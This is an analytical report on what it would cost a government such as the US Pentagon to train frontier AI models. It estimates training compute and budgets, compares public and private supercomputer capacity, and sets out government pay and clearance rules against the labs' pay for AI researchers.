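Labs rarely publish how much compute they use to train a model. Epoch AI estimates it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, or from the size of the model and its training data. If it has neither set of figures, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known. The table converts five of these estimates into dollars, assuming 30 percent utilisation and a price of $2 an hour. The figures for the first four models come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of very large models.

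| Model | Release | Estimated operations | Cost on these assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | $0.04 billion |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4×10²⁵ | $0.12 billion |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5×10²⁶ | $0.28 billion |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6×10²⁶ | $0.86 billion |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | $0.94 billion |

The last column is for comparing the runs and does not show what the labs paid. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4 on older, slower chips. Epoch AI rates its estimate for Grok-3 as high-precision but calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative, with a likely range from 5×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁶. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models of known size, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

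The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six. Costs have grown more slowly because each operation has become cheaper. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to track the inflation-adjusted cost of hardware and energy for the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or a doubling every year. Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models, so the true increase may be larger.

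In autumn 2026, Grok 4's training run was still the largest in Epoch AI's records, although labs had since released much more capable models. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5×10²⁷ operations by July 2026 and cost $4.7 billion on the same assumptions.

That figure may be too high, because OpenAI broke with the trend in 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations for pretraining alone to continue that pattern, and OpenAI used far less. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4.5 had a very large pretraining run but disappointed many people. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5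 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

### What labs spend around the final run

Before a final training run, a lab's researchers test ideas on small models and check whether the successful ones still help at larger sizes. They also generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, and train some models that the lab never releases. R&D compute includes this work and the final runs, but not serving customers.

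Denain and Wu estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu matched a year of R&D compute spending to the models released in a 12-month period starting one quarter later, because developers pay for computing months before a release. They then estimated the operations behind each model and priced them with the formula. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and, where a company had disclosed too little, the number of operations.

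| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

These shares cover all the models each company released in the period, so the share for any single model is smaller. For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other R&D computing, and MiniMax spent between three and four.

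MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, close to the other two companies' shares. That figure is probably too low, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs but could not remove the experiments behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its reported R&D compute covers only rented computing, not the hardware it owns.

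The study measures spending rather than computing operations. Chips often stand idle during experiments while researchers fix errors or prepare the next test. Labs try to keep chips busy throughout a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Spending is the more useful measure for a budget because a lab pays for idle chips too.

Three companies are also too few to establish a general rule. The result is still informative because final runs took up less than a quarter of R&D compute at all three, even though OpenAI spent over 20 times as much as either Chinese company and works in a different market.

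A company that follows the leaders might skip many experiments by learning from their results. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. Epoch AI notes that followers still have to work out which ideas succeed. Even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model.

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, as reported by Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, but the split does not separate final runs from experiments. Better data may follow, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes sharing compute allocation with the public,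 as one of three measures.

### How reinforcement learning changes the accounting

After pretraining, labs improve their models through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, such as fixing software bugs, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to use the approaches that succeeded. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering a customer's request. This work uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model writes its answers piece by piece.

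The formula therefore needs a separate utilisation figure for this stage. Denain and Wu give a range of 5–20 percent in their main text and 1–10 percent in their appendix, compared with 15–35 percent for pretraining. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose that a fifth of the 5×10²⁶ operations were for reinforcement learning, and the rest were for pretraining at 30 percent utilisation:

| Utilisation in reinforcement learning | Cost of reinforcement learning | Cost of whole run | Reinforcement learning's share of cost |
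|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.19 billion | $0.94 billion | 20% |
| 10% | $0.56 billion | $1.31 billion | 43% |
| 5% | $1.12 billion | $1.87 billion | 60% |
| 1% | $5.62 billion | $6.37 billion | 88% |

Two models trained with the same number of operations can therefore cost very different amounts. A lab that moves compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning could report a training run with fewer operations and still pay more.

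Reinforcement learning also makes it harder for outsiders to estimate the size of a training run. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has no figures for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, because their benchmark scores may not relate to training compute as earlier models' scores did.

It is also less clear what counts as one final run. A lab can pretrain a model once, then apply reinforcement learning to it several times and release each result under a new name. Denain and Wu count the original pretraining only once, which avoids inflating the total. A ministry could also improve a good pretrained model without paying to pretrain it again, but it would first have to obtain that model.

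### A yearly budget for a new entrant

A budget of $0.94 billion for a model the size of Grok 4 would cover only one training run. A defence ministry would need more money for the experiments that make a run likely to succeed, and for a second run if the first disappointed, as GPT-4.5 did. It would also need researchers, engineers, training data and chips to serve the finished model to users.

Company accounts give an idea of these other costs. The table uses Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. The Anthropic figures are the least certain because they are based on press reports of the company's projections in December 2025.

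| Company | R&D compute | Serving users | Staff and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 59% | 3% | 38% |

Even R&D compute as a whole, of which final runs are a small part, made up only about half of each company's expenses. A budget for a government or company starting from nothing might look like this:

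| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | One run of 5×10²⁶ operations, at 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour | $0.94 billion |
| Experiments, synthetic data and failed runs | The final run takes 20% of R&D compute, a little less than at MiniMax | $3.74 billion |
| Staff, data, security and overheads | Half as much as R&D compute | $2.34 billion |
| Serving users | A tenth as much as R&D compute | $0.47 billion |
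| **Total** | | **$7.5 billion** |

Staff and overheads are assumed to be a smaller share of spending on R&D compute than at any of the three companies, where they came to between 66 and 94 percent. A ministry would not need to advertise or sell its model, though it might spend more on security. The serving budget would be enough to rent about 27,000 H100s all year. That could be enough for office work but not for large numbers of AI agents, which run for hours at a time.

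The budget's $4.7 billion for R&D compute is close to what frontier labs recently spent. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, and Anthropic about $4.1 billion in 2025. That $4.7 billion would be enough to rent about 267,000 H100s for a year, fewer than the 386,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2024.

The total depends most on the share of R&D compute used for the final training run. If the entrant needed as many experiments as OpenAI did, that share would be about 10 percent and the yearly budget would double to $15 billion. A chip price of $3 an hour would raise the budget to about $10 billion. If the entrant aimed for 2.5×10²⁷ operations, the size the long-run trend implies for mid-2026, it would need about $28 billion, even if staff and other costs didn't rise.

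A government that wanted to own its computers would have to pay more upfront. At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, enough capacity for both R&D and serving would cost about $15 billion. That is a little under half of the $33.7 billion the Pentagon requested to procure AI computing for fiscal 2027.

The combined yearly AI budgets of the United Kingdom and France would barely cover the final run. The research programmes of the Pentagon's AI office had $1.6 billion in fiscal 2026, about a fifth of the entrant's budget. Only the Pentagon's unfunded computing request comes close to that budget, at $7.7 billion a year when spread over six years.

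The cost would also rise while a government prepared. If the cost of matching the frontier kept doubling every year, a project that took two years to win funding and build a data centre would need four times its original budget. Total compute spending, which includes the cost of serving customers, is growing faster, roughly quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI, according to You. According to R&D World, Anthropic's R&D expenses in the first half of 2026 were $9.74 billion, more than the new entrant's budget for a full year.

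## How much AI computing power do governments own?

Governments and universities owned about 15 percent of the AI supercomputer capacity that researchers could identify in March 2025, and probably a smaller share of the true total. El Capitan in California, the largest known public system, had 22 percent of the capacity of the largest private system at that time and about 6 percent by May 2026. The Pentagon's $46 billion request would buy roughly as much computing power as the largest private campus has now, but it would be spread over many sites.

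### Public and private shares since 2019

In 2019 governments owned the leading AI supercomputers. Summit, which the US Energy Department ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 Nvidia chips, needed 13 megawatts of power and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, which xAI had built in Memphis. It had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 megawatts and cost about $7 billion in hardware.

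*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) traces this shift with data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. It includes systems that stood on one campus, used chips suited to AI training and had at least 1 percent of the capacity of the world's leading system when they started up. It classifies a system as public if a government or a university owned it, so "public" is much broader than "military".

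| Measure | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known capacity, 2019 | Just under 40% | About 60% |
| Share of known capacity, March 2025 | About 80% | About 15% |
| Yearly growth of the leading systems | 2.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Yearly growth of total capacity | 2.7-fold | 1.8-fold |

Systems with both public and private owners or funders make up the rest. The last row comes from Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset.

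At these rates, the leading private system's advantage over the leading public one doubles about every two years. In March 2025, El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had a capacity of roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents, 22 percent of Colossus's capacity.

Pilz and colleagues attribute the change to a new use for supercomputers, as companies began training products that people would pay for. The results attracted investors who paid for still larger machines. Governments had built their supercomputers for many kinds of scientific research, on budgets that grew slowly.

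The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so adding a single large system could noticeably change the shares. It probably overstates the public share, because governments tend to publish details of their machines, whereas the dataset includes only about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's.

A rough calculation suggests that the 15 percent figure for the public share could be much too high. The American, Chinese and EU systems in the dataset had a combined capacity of about 1 million H100-equivalents, of which about 150,000 were public. If the dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, the world total was 5 to 10 million. If it also includes nearly every public system, the public share was only 1.5 to 3 percent. The true share is probably between that and 15 percent. Counting small university clusters, which fall below the dataset's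 size threshold, could raise the share slightly, but the threshold also excludes small company clusters.

### The gap in late 2026

Private sites have grown even faster since the study. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus campus, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents, 17 times the capacity of El Capitan. Epoch AI forecast that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would pass 1 million H100-equivalents that July.

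Chip ownership data also suggest that the public share is small. Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than 100 times the capacity of El Capitan.

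Epoch AI's data have no separate category for governments. Epoch AI puts the US national laboratories under "Other", with smaller cloud companies and businesses that buy their own chips. Chinese companies and other AI firms also hold part of the remaining 29 percent, so governments can own only a fraction of it.

The term "sovereign AI" can make that fraction look larger than it is. Nvidia uses it for computing projects supported by governments outside the United States, which made up around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025. But companies appear to own most of these projects, according to Epoch AI. In the Pentagon's request, by contrast, "sovereign" mainly means that the government would own the machines.

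### What the US government has

As a simple test, a government machine could train a frontier model if it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's within nine months, the longest a run can last and still make economic sense. That would take roughly 71,000 H100-equivalents running at 30 percent utilisation and doing no other work.

| System | Who owns it | Who may use it | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
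|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | Energy Department | Nuclear weapons scientists | About 15 months |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Companies supply it, the government hosts it | Government researchers and the companies | Probably over a year |
| Solstice, Argonne (planned) | Public-private partnership | Government researchers and partners | About 80 days |
| Mission and Vision, Los Alamos (planned) | Energy Department | Weapons scientists and other researchers | Unknown |
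| Military high-performance computing programme | Pentagon | Military scientists and contractors | Impractical |
| Classified cloud regions | Cloud companies | Agencies that rent them | Unknown |

El Capitan fails the test for Grok 4, but it would have been a frontier machine a few years ago. On the same assumptions, it could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in under three weeks and one the size of Claude Opus 4's in about four and a half months. The experiments before the run would take much longer than the run itself. The Energy Department would also have to interrupt the machine's main use, simulating nuclear weapons so that the United States can maintain them without test explosions.

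The department's newer AI systems belong to the Genesis Mission, a programme President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. Lux, which uses AMD chips, is the first AI supercomputer the mission has deployed, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The department brought it online in less than a year.

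Lux is part of a $1 billion partnership with AMD that also covers a later machine, Discovery. The companies provide the equipment and the capital, the department provides the site, and both sides share the computing power. At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the whole $1 billion would buy about 20,000, so Lux is very unlikely to reach the 71,000 needed.

Solstice is much larger. The department announced it in October 2025 with Nvidia and Oracle, and plans to install 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Each Blackwell chip counts as 2.3 to 2.5 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's cluster data, so Solstice would have about 230,000 to 250,000. That is almost as many as the 267,000 H100s in the new entrant's research budget in the previous section, so Solstice is the only announced government system that could clearly train a model the size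 of Grok 4. It had apparently not entered service as of the department's November 2026 summary.

The department would still have to choose to use Solstice that way. The Genesis Mission supports 297 research projects at 369 institutions, on subjects such as nuclear reactors and the electric grid. A frontier training run would take a machine away from those projects for months. The companies' share of the computing power would also complicate the decision.

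Companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also pledged AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission. Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) reported pledges worth $2.4 billion, and the total had reached $2.5 billion by late November. OpenAI plans to spend that much on compute about every 18 days in 2026.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two more machines, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA, 2026). It wants both machines to run AI agents as well as conventional simulations.

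The Pentagon's own supercomputers are less suited to training AI. Its High Performance Computing Modernization Program runs shared centres where military scientists and contractors design aircraft, forecast weather and simulate weapons. The machines it had publicly listed by 2025 used mostly conventional processors and had at most hundreds of AI chips each. They could train small models for particular sensors or weapons, but not a frontier model.

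The military can rent extra computing power for secret work. Amazon and Microsoft run groups of data centres, called cloud regions, that are cut off from the public internet and built for secret and top secret data. In 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle worth up to $9 billion in total. An agency that uses one of these regions controls its own data and software, but the company owns the chips and decides, within the contract, when to replace them or add more.

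These regions may soon contain more computing than any government laboratory. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US agencies, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top secret, secret and less restricted government regions. That is slightly more capacity than the Pentagon could build with its whole $46 billion request. If Amazon carries out the plan, the US government could have access to enough classified computing to train a large model without owning any of it. But many agencies would share the capacity, and most would want to run models rather than train them.

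### Allied public systems

US allies have less computing power. The United States and China have 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS. The table shows three large public supercomputers that entered service in allied countries in 2025. Each of their Nvidia chips has the same rated speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent.

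| System | Country | AI chips | Main users | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | About 24,000 | European researchers and companies | 2.2 years |
| ABCI 3.0 | Japan | 6,128 | Japanese researchers and companies | 9 years |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | 5,448 | British researchers | 10 years |

Even working together, these three machines would need about 18 months, and longer in practice because they are in different countries with slow connections between them. All three are civilian, and a defence ministry could not put classified data on them without changing how they operate. The table leaves out classified machines such as France's Asgard.

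Larger projects in allied countries usually depend on private money. Epoch AI's cluster data include a planned one-gigawatt campus in France, with French and Emirati backing, that could hold around 500,000 chips by 2028. Epoch AI lists its ownership as mixed and Mistral as the user. France would therefore host a large AI data centre, but the French state would not necessarily control what runs there.

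### What the Pentagon's request would build

The government would own most of the planned system, but the Department of War would also pay for some capacity that contractors would own and operate. The department intends to share the system with other federal agencies.

The core would be hardened data centres at several sites. Each would meet the standards for a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, where staff may handle the most closely held intelligence. Such facilities need controlled entry, protection against eavesdropping and government accreditation before they can open. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon plans to build the sites at the same time, which could save years but would make them compete for the same specialised builders and equipment.

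The department would also expand regional computing centres inside and outside the continental United States. Some would be near the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations in areas such as Europe and the Pacific. A model running nearby can answer faster and keep working if an enemy cuts the connection to the United States. These centres suit inference better than training, because a training run needs chips that are close together and connected by very fast links.

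The request also mentions a "strategic training core", which the regional centres would support. The department doesn't explain how large it would be or what it would train. It could train general-purpose models from scratch or adapt commercial models to classified data, which needs far less computing power. Adapting commercial models seems more likely at first, because the CDAO already does this.

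The smallest part of the system would be modular computing units in containers that troops could take into the field. Amazon and the weapons company Anduril already have a joint venture for mobile data centres near the front line (Novelly, *Anduril and Amazon’s mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*, 2026). Such a unit can run a finished model on local sensor data, but it has too few chips to train a large one.

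### How large would it be?

Epoch AI estimates that data centres cost $38 billion per gigawatt, counting all the power a site needs, including cooling. At that price, $46 billion would buy about 1.2 gigawatts. A second Epoch AI estimate counts only server power and puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt, so the same sum would buy 1.05 gigawatts. The two results are consistent because cooling and other equipment typically add about a fifth to the power a large company's servers need.

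Secure construction would reduce the computing power the request could buy, but it would not raise the price of computing hardware, which makes up $30 billion of the $44 billion cost of a gigawatt of server power. If security doubled all the other costs, a gigawatt would cost $58 billion and the full request would buy about 0.8 gigawatts.

However, only $33.7 billion of the request is for procurement. That would buy 0.77 gigawatts of server power at ordinary prices, or 0.58 gigawatts if security doubled the other costs. The remaining $12.3 billion is for operation and maintenance, which is far more than the roughly $0.9 billion a year it costs to run a gigawatt. Some of that money would probably pay for the contractor-owned capacity.

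The table compares the request with private campuses, using server power from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Site | November 2026 | When complete |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | Under 1,531 MW |
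| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Under 824 MW | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Under 824 MW | 1,750 MW in 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | Under 824 MW | 1,632 MW in 2028 |
| Pentagon request, all $46 billion | None | About 1,050 MW |
| Pentagon request, procurement only | None | About 770 MW |

Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The whole Pentagon request may therefore be somewhat larger or smaller than Amazon's New Carlisle campus is today, but it is very likely smaller than Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin will be when finished. New Carlisle is a single site for one main customer, while the Pentagon's capacity would cover many sites and uses.

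The training runs the Pentagon could complete would depend on how much of the money went to the training core. At New Carlisle's cost, the procurement money would buy about 670,000 H100-equivalents. With a fifth of them, the core could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in under five months. A run five times larger, the size the long-run trend implies for mid-2026, would take about two years. With half the chips, the core could finish the larger run in nine to ten months, slightly over the economic limit, but would have no spare capacity for experiments.

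These estimates assume that Congress funds the request and that the Pentagon pays what Amazon did. They also compare a future system with today's private sites. Epoch AI forecasts that Meta's Hyperion will have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than five times what the procurement money would buy at New Carlisle's cost. Newer chips would give the Pentagon more computing power per dollar by then, but companies would benefit too.

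### Private data centres on military land

The armed services are also offering land to companies. In November 2026 the Army invited proposals for data centres and power plants at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, as Wilkins reported in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (2026). Developers would lease the land long-term and have to build their own power supply, because the Army will not consider a proposal for a data centre alone. The Air Force had offered land at five bases a year earlier.

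The offer suits both sides because developers struggle to find large sites with enough electricity, and the Army has land but needs private capital to develop it. An earlier call for ideas on working with the Army on such projects drew 200 proposals from industry. In *The Army wants to build a better data center*, Myers (2026) reported in June that the Army was moving ahead with data centres among other projects.

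A data centre on a military base can belong to a private company. The Army's invitation is for "commercial" facilities, so under an ordinary lease the developer would own the building and the machines, and its customers would decide what to run on them. The Army would control the land and the entrance to the base. It could obtain computing power only if the lease reserved some or if it rented capacity like any other customer. Federal law lets the military accept rent for such land in kind as well as in cash, so it can negotiate for services instead of money.

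Before a commercial data centre could handle classified work, the government would have to approve its building, staff and network. A fence and armed guards would not be enough. A developer that wanted mainly commercial customers might not accept the extra cost and restrictions.

Federal ownership of a site can help a private lab expand. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion that would let OpenAI lease a federally owned data centre campus in Ohio. The guarantee would cover construction debt and the lease, and a separate purchase of Nvidia's chips could reach $350 billion. The government controls the site's power supply, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which AI company would receive it. The government would have a strong say over who got the campus, but OpenAI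 would use it to train and run models once the lease began.

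## Where do the leading AI researchers work?

Most leading AI researchers work for private companies. Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025. In 2024, they hired 288 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, while governments hired nine. A senior researcher who left a frontier lab for a US federal job could easily give up more than $1 million a year, and many of the best researchers could not get a security clearance. AI agents now do much of the labs' routine research, and so far they have probably helped the labs more than governments.

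### How concentrated are they?

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had roughly 4,000 in late 2025. In September 2025, both companies still had far fewer employees than Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI (2025).

These figures overstate the number of researchers, because they include sales staff, lawyers and recruiters. Epoch AI found strong growth in the labs' job postings for technical roles that help client companies deploy AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about how its staff use AI agents, uses "researcher" broadly, for everyone in the company's research organisation, including some people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Far fewer people could lead the training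 of a frontier model, and outsiders can only guess how many.

Headcounts are also hard to compare between labs. Epoch AI looks for reports of full-time, permanent staff, so it leaves out part-time contractors who produce training data. For Google it counts only the main AI division, although other parts of the company also work on AI.

New PhDs are easier to count. The table uses survey figures for graduates in the United States and Canada, taken from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics.

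| First job of new AI PhDs | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 9 |
| **Total** | **362** | **442** |

Industry's share of new PhDs' first jobs fell from 77 to 65 percent, but only because universities hired more people. Government's share, which includes non-defence agencies, rose to 2 percent. The survey misses experienced researchers who change employers and people without a PhD, some of whom do important work at the labs.

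The third measure is who builds the models. Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI identified in 2025, companies built 87, companies and universities together built five, and a university alone built one, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI had 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven. A company that releases many versions scores higher on this count, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic does not mean it has almost three times as many good researchers. Epoch AI chooses the models by criteria such as performance and citations, so the count would leave out any secret government model.

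### What can each side pay?

The US government pays most of its professional staff on a scale called the General Schedule, which is capped at $197,200 a year in 2026. For a few critical posts, an agency can get permission to pay up to $253,100, or more with the President's approval. Bonuses generally cannot raise a person's total pay for the year above $253,100 either. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has special authority to hire scientists for limited terms without going through the slow civil service process, but its pay is still far below an AI lab's.

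Contractors have more freedom in setting pay. A company that runs a laboratory for the government sets its own salaries, and in 2025 it could generally charge the government up to $671,000 for one employee's pay. Agencies can make exceptions to this limit for scientists and engineers.

The largest offers from companies are far higher. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few people in leadership roles had received offers that large. The New York Times reported the next month that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. That averages $62.5 million a year, roughly 317 times the General Schedule limit. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered another researcher, Andrew Tulloch,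 up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, but Meta called that description inaccurate.

Such offers went to very few people, and company accounts are a better guide to ordinary pay. OpenAI's British arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Most of this was salaries and share awards. A small office can have an unusual number of senior people, so the company-wide average may differ.

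Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on all its staff in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. That is an annual rate of about $1.2 million for each of the 5,300 people it employed in September. The true average was probably higher, because Anthropic was growing quickly and had fewer staff in those six months. Share-based pay alone rose by $1.9 billion from a year earlier, so shares made up at least 60 percent of the total.

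In six months, Anthropic spent almost twice as much on its staff as the research programmes of the Pentagon's AI office received for all of fiscal 2026. It can afford this because its revenue was more than $6.6 million per employee over the 12 months to September.

A government's limit on individual pay is a bigger obstacle to hiring researchers than its total budget. The new entrant's budget, worked out above, allowed $2.34 billion a year for staff, data, security and overheads. That would cover the salaries of nearly 12,000 people at the General Schedule limit, but under 2,000 at Anthropic's minimum average.

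### An example: two years in government

Suppose a senior researcher at a lab earns a salary of $400,000 a year and receives $4 million in shares in equal parts over four years. The total is $1.4 million a year, not far above the minimum average at Anthropic. The Pentagon then asks the researcher to work there for two years. The table shows how much accepting would cost the researcher, before tax and ignoring pensions and pay rises.

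| What happens to the lab's shares | Two years' pay at the lab | Loss at the $197,200 limit | Loss at the $253,100 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| They double in value | $4.8 million | $4.4 million | $4.3 million |
| They keep their value | $2.8 million | $2.4 million | $2.3 million |
| They lose half their value | $1.8 million | $1.4 million | $1.3 million |
| They become worthless | $0.8 million | $0.4 million | $0.3 million |

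The higher federal limit makes little difference unless the shares collapse. Even then, the researcher would earn over 50 percent more at the lab.

Shares the researcher already owns are a separate problem, because federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. The researcher might have to sell the shares or stay out of decisions about the lab. Shares in a private company can be difficult to sell, and a government adviser on frontier AI would not be much use if they had to stay out of every discussion of OpenAI.

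A researcher who has already earned tens of millions of dollars may care less about any of this. Governments therefore have their best chance with people who are already rich or early in their careers, and they have tried to recruit both.

### Barriers other than pay

A US security clearance normally requires citizenship, which excludes a large share of AI researchers from secret work. Agencies grant non-citizens limited access to secrets only in rare cases. According to Stanford HAI, 55 percent of the people who earned PhDs in AI software fields at US universities in 2024 were not US residents. The other 45 percent probably include some permanent residents who are not citizens, so fewer than half of the graduates could apply for a clearance straight away.

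Established researchers are just as international. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers at US institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Some of those from China will since have become US citizens, but relatives or property abroad can still delay or prevent a security clearance.

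The labs can hire many of these people without requiring a security clearance, but fewer are now arriving. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. If the decline continues, fewer foreign researchers will become citizens whom the Pentagon could hire.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so it is part of what a lab offers them. In late 2025, OpenAI used half of its capacity to develop models, which came to nearly 220 H100-equivalents for each of its about 4,000 employees, including those who don't train models. At the same amount per person, Isambard-AI, the British government's large public supercomputer, would be enough for 25 people, and El Capitan for about 200.

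Universities and some companies used to give researchers more freedom to publish than secret government work did, but the difference has narrowed. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and the most capable models are now the least transparent. Researchers at AI companies may not be able to publish much either, but they can tell a future employer which model they worked on, which people on classified projects often can't do.

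Some researchers also object to military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In early 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. These objections have not stopped the companies from selling to the Pentagon, which Google now supplies with Gemini.

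Surveys suggest that AI specialists' objections to military work depend on what the work is. In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most of the AI professionals it surveyed in US industry were positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects, and were keener on humanitarian ones. A 2021 survey of machine learning researchers, led by Baobao Zhang, found that 58 percent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, while far fewer opposed work on military logistics. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so opinions may have changed.

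Weapons work is hard to separate from other work on a general-purpose model, since the same model could plan deliveries or choose targets. Many of the scientists who joined wartime weapons projects thought their country was in a race for survival. A government that could not persuade AI researchers of something similar would lose some of them, however much it paid.

### What governments have tried

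In June 2025 the US Army created Detachment 201, a reserve unit for technology executives. Its first four members, who became lieutenant colonels, were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was then advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They kept their civilian jobs and were each expected to serve about 120 hours a year, for a combined 480 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time job.

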